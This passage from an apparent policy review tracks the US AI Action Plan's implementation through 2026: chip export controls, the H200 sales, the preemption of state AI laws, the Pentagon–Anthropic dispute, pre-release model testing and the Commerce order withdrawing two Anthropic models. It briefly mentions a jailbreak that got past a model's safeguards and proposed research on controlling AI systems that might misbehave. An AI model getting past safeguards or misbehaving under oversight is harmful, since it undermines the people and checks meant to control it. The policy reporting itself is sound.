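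Cara Labrador, a senior researcher at the institute, proposed a reserve of AI experts who already have security clearances and could start work immediately in an emergency. The plan includes a talent exchange between agencies, but she noted that most AI experts work outside government, and that hiring them and getting them clearances takes months.

### Money for states with AI laws

Labrador also criticised a clause that is not among the four weaknesses Wildeford identified. The plan tells the White House budget office to work with agencies to consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funding. States with "burdensome" AI rules could lose funds, while states with "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation should keep theirs. The plan does not define any of these terms. A state that required safety reports from AI developers might therefore lose a grant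 to teach AI skills in its colleges, depending on which officials read the law.

The clause worried its critics more because the Senate had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws three weeks before the plan's launch, where Trump told the audience that "you can't have one state holding you up". Mowshowitz could accept agencies using the clause against rules that obstruct power lines and data centres, but he would object if they used it against laws such as New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-model safety bill.

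Labrador agreed that conflicting state laws were worth avoiding, but objected that Washington would punish states for filling a gap it had not yet filled itself, possibly by cutting money for programmes unrelated to AI. She wanted a federal law that would make developers take security seriously, guard against the theft of models and help the government react quickly to dangerous capabilities. Wildeford did not mention the clause in his statements through IAPS.

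## August 2025 to December 2026: what the administration did next

### Huawei's chips and the H200

On 6 August, two weeks after the plan came out, Wildeford (2025) defended the chip controls in "Z.ai and Huawei aren't defeating US export controls", an essay in *The Power Law*. He warned in the subtitle that "loosening restrictions now would surrender America's technological advantage". Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so American companies need a licence to sell it advanced chips.

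Estimates of Huawei's production support him. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its output would still provide only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and only 2 per cent in 2027, even though Huawei's chip production would have grown fivefold. If the performance of Huawei's chips stayed the same, that implies the computing power of Nvidia's output would grow roughly twelvefold over those two years.

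Trump loosened the controls anyway. On 8 December 2025 he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best AI chip Nvidia could sell there. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Mowshowitz reproduced the announcement in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* (2025), along with two reactions from Wildeford. Trump had promised "conditions that allow for continued strong National Security". Wildeford wondered what those conditions would be and added, "Seems important!" The same day, the Justice Department unsealed a guilty plea in a smuggling case and described the H200 and its predecessor as "among the most advanced GPUs ever developed". Wildeford wrote, "this DOJ really gets it. Trump should listen."

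Mowshowitz's post takes its longer arguments from other people, including Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire pointed out that China did not plan to make a better chip than the H200 until late 2027. He also feared that the sale would set a rule of thumb that China may always buy chips that are 18 months old, which would give it much better chips each year without having to make them. Mowshowitz added that chip factories were already running at full capacity, so every H200 made for China took the place of a chip for an American customer.

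Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the discussions who said Trump saw less risk in the sales because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Wildeford had disputed much the same premise in August. Huawei can match a cabinet of Nvidia chips by wiring together a larger number of its own weaker ones, but each such system uses up more of a limited supply, so matching Nvidia on a single system does not mean Huawei can match its total output.

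The administration also hoped American competition would hurt Huawei in its home market. Within a week, David Sacks, who had backed the policy, doubted it would work. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports an interview in which he said China had seen through the strategy and was "rejecting our chips". China later approved some imports, with conditions meant to protect its own chipmakers.

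On 13 January 2026, the government answered Wildeford's question about Trump's conditions. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* explains that BIS, the export control office, issued a rule that day for the H200 and equivalent chips. A buyer still needs a licence, but the government is now willing to grant one, deciding on each application separately and limiting how many chips can go to China. This may be why the Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that the administration had "yet to make major revisions" to Biden's chip controls, while McGuire called the H200 decision the biggest change in China policy of Trump's second term.

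The case for the new policy depends partly on how soon AI will become far more powerful. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the controls had not stopped DeepSeek and Alibaba from building highly capable models. A lead of a year or two is very valuable if one country might build superintelligence during it, but if progress is slow, it is an ordinary commercial advantage that America could reasonably trade for revenue. Wildeford wanted the government to prepare for AGI, so he had more reason than most to protect the lead.

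In 2026 Z.ai produced the best evidence against the title of Wildeford's August essay. The company says it trained its GLM-5 models on roughly 100,000 Huawei chips and used no Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai free GLM-5.2 tops the open-weight AI rankings on all-Huawei silicon* reports that GLM-5.2 became the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It scored 81 on a test of command-line work, against 85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware concluded that the controls had "evidently failed".

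That goes further than the evidence. Z.ai showed that Huawei's chips can train a model close to the frontier, which some supporters of the controls had doubted. But training such a model takes only one large cluster of chips. The controls also limit how many such clusters China can build and how many customers each model can serve. IAPS predicted in March 2025 that a chip shortage would restrict deployment first.

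### An order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, three days after the H200 announcement, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, notes that California had enacted significant AI regulations that autumn, including SB 53, its frontier safety law, and that another proposed moratorium on state regulation had just failed in Congress.

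A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and money. It set up a process to identify state AI policies the administration might challenge, and tied the results to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. This went further than the plan's clause on state funding, which Wildeford's colleague Cara Labrador had criticised.

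The law firm Gibson Dunn did not expect quick results from the executive order. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), it advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Courts usually strike down a state law under preemption because it conflicts with a federal law, and Congress had passed no general AI law.

On 20 March 2026, the White House announced its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asks Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. Wilson Sonsini's *AI Newsletter Q1 2026* (2026) describes the framework as a step towards the uniform national policy that Trump wanted. States would keep their powers over child protection, zoning, public services and their own purchases of AI. The framework also asks Congress to prevent censorship and to deal with the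 effects of data centres on nearby communities.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Between the December order and the March framework, Wildeford discussed a different use of executive power. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to let the armed forces use its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Claude was then the only frontier AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons without human oversight, limits the Pentagon had accepted before changing its mind.

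Hegseth threatened to cancel the $200 million contract. He also threatened either to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would stop other Pentagon contractors from doing business with it, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for national emergencies, to force the company to comply. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, Wildeford observed that these last two threats contradicted each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to the armed forces and the other that it is indispensable to them.

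Wildeford published the essay on the day of the deadline, after Anthropic had refused. He thought the Pentagon's principle was "entirely defensible", because a missile manufacturer does not choose the military's targets. He also understood why officials distrusted technology companies. Google had abandoned Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, which left military analysts without tools they had been promised. But he argued that if the Pentagon no longer liked its contract with Anthropic, it should simply end it.

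He then compared the threats with the AI Action Plan, which in his reading "emphasized that American competitiveness depends on letting the private sector lead". He called this "the right posture", which is clearer praise for the plan's general approach than anything in his two IAPS statements of July 2025. The threats went against that approach, and he called them potentially the biggest regulatory overreach on AI by any administration so far.

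Wildeford's main argument was that if the Pentagon can punish a company for terms the Pentagon once accepted, the safest choice for the next company is to stay off classified networks. That would undermine the plan's aim of moving more government AI work into secure facilities. A counterargument is that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to "all lawful purposes". Wildeford replied that none of them was yet working on classified networks under real operational pressure, so they had given up little by agreeing.

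Ending the contract would leave open the question of who makes the rules for military AI. Wildeford wanted Congress to set reliability standards, require incident reports, oversee autonomous weapons and limit surveillance that uses AI. He also asked Congress to fund "military-grade AI" that can carry out a commander's intentions and resist sabotage. The plan had given DARPA a research programme on closely related problems. Wildeford thought the agency had made progress but needed dedicated funding, which only Congress can provide.

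The podcaster Robert Wiblin recounts that Hegseth carried out one of his threats by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

### Testing models before release

By May the administration had become much more interested in what frontier models could do, largely because of Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. People involved in the discussions told the Wilson Center that Anthropic's leaders had described the model to the White House in March as an "unstoppable weapon".

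On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the White House was also considering an order to stop companies from interfering with the government's use of AI, which had been the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. Mowshowitz had asked in July 2025 how the government would get to test models before release. The agreements partly answered his question, but CAISI still could not order a company to delay a release.

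Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) compares the new approach with Biden's. Biden had issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on taking office, but his officials were now considering broadly similar policies.

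The administration found it hard to agree on an executive order. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign one on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, blamed last-minute calls from the industry, even though the draft disclaimed any power to compel companies. Trump said he worried it would be too burdensome. He signed it on 2 June with one change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, thought opinion had moved so far that doing nothing was no longer a realistic option.

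WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) divides the order into two main parts. One improves cybersecurity to prepare for advanced AI. The other sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" before public release. This goes further than the July plan, which mentioned only testing in partnership with developers. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the order evidence that the administration had "little appetite to regulate" after briefly considering licences for the most powerful models.

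### Two models withdrawn

Ten days later the government forced two models off the market. Anthropic had planned to release Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2* quotes an Axios report that the company had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

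At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The order could cover people inside the country because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Mowshowitz writes in *American Government Takes Down Claude* that Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because it had no way to check its users' citizenship.

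Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports Anthropic's reply that the same jailbreak worked on models that had been on sale for months. If so, withdrawing the two newest models would remove only part of the danger, unless they could do much more harm than the older ones once jailbroken.

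Commerce eased the controls in stages, first allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies. In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls on both models and said it would begin restoring access the next day. Meanwhile OpenAI scaled back the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, as TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026) reports.

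These events changed what "voluntary" meant in the order of 2 June, because a developer considering refusing a government request now knows that Commerce can take a model off the market within a day.

With the letter, as with the Pentagon's threats in February, officials used a law written for another purpose against an American developer, because Congress had passed no law on frontier models. But the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, whereas Commerce acted because it feared that Fable's safeguards were too weak. Someone could object to the Pentagon's threats and still want the government to have a lawful way to do what Commerce did, with published criteria and a right of appeal.

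### One year on

The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026 and gave credit only for progress it could verify there.

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had completed or partly implemented 59 per cent of the recommendations. A recommendation counts as completed if an agency produced the document or programme it called for, whether or not that achieved its purpose. Each recommendation also counts equally, so a guidance document counts as much as a reform of the electricity grid. On the other hand, agencies may have done some of the 33 unverifiable tasks in secret, particularly those for the intelligence services.

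**Evaluations** had advanced further than most security measures. CAISI had published tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to assess Kimi K3's hacking abilities. All three models are Chinese, so these reports do more to answer the plan's call to study foreign AI than its call to find dangerous abilities in American models. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results when they bought AI or protected critical infrastructure.

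Progress on **biosecurity** was much slower. Institutions with federal life-science funding still followed the 2024 DNA screening framework, under which they buy from suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The Wilson Center found no replacement with the enforcement the plan requested, more than a year after the date the Center for Health Security had expected an updated framework. It also did not find the promised system for DNA companies to share information about suspicious customers.

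On **infrastructure**, the Wilson Center could not attribute a single finished data centre or megawatt of power to the plan. Two data-centre projects, in Richmond and Ohio, had entered the FAST-41 permitting process. The Energy Department had selected four federal sites and offered about $1.9 billion to improve transmission lines. Federal regulators had also ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. The Wilson Center blamed the delay mainly on how hard it has become to build anything large in America, and thought much of the remaining work would need Congress. This fits Wildeford's complaint about permits, although most big projects could not have been finished in the first year under any law.

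Some of the plan's work on secure computing was also at an early stage. NIST had published a first draft of its security guidance for AI data centres, and the president had told agencies in a memorandum to prepare a roadmap for high-security computing. Wildeford, who evidently still saw a gap, offered research fellows at MATS a project in 2026 to write a government strategy for protecting model weights, arguing that no frontier company was yet secure against the most capable state attackers. He offered another on controlling AI systems that might misbehave, a research field he thought had produced "almost no policy translation". The plan had funded neither a strategy for private laboratories nor rules based on control research.

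### More reports of smuggling

Reports of restricted chips reaching China continued. In congressional testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said recent cases suggested that "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. He urged Congress to pass a package of bipartisan bills to strengthen export controls. In early 2026, Wildeford's newsletter carried a guest post in favour of paying whistleblowers who report export violations. IAPS had also proposed such payments to the White House. According to Reletter's *The Power Law*, Wildeford's former colleague Erich Grunewald wrote the post.

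Around the start of December, the New York Times reported that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had ended up with companies in China. *Policy*, AIAIAI.FYI's page of news summaries, also records Jensen Huang telling members of Congress that Nvidia had not believed its chips were going to China. Nvidia was adding a chief compliance officer and chip-location software, sixteen months after the plan asked agencies to "explore" location verification.
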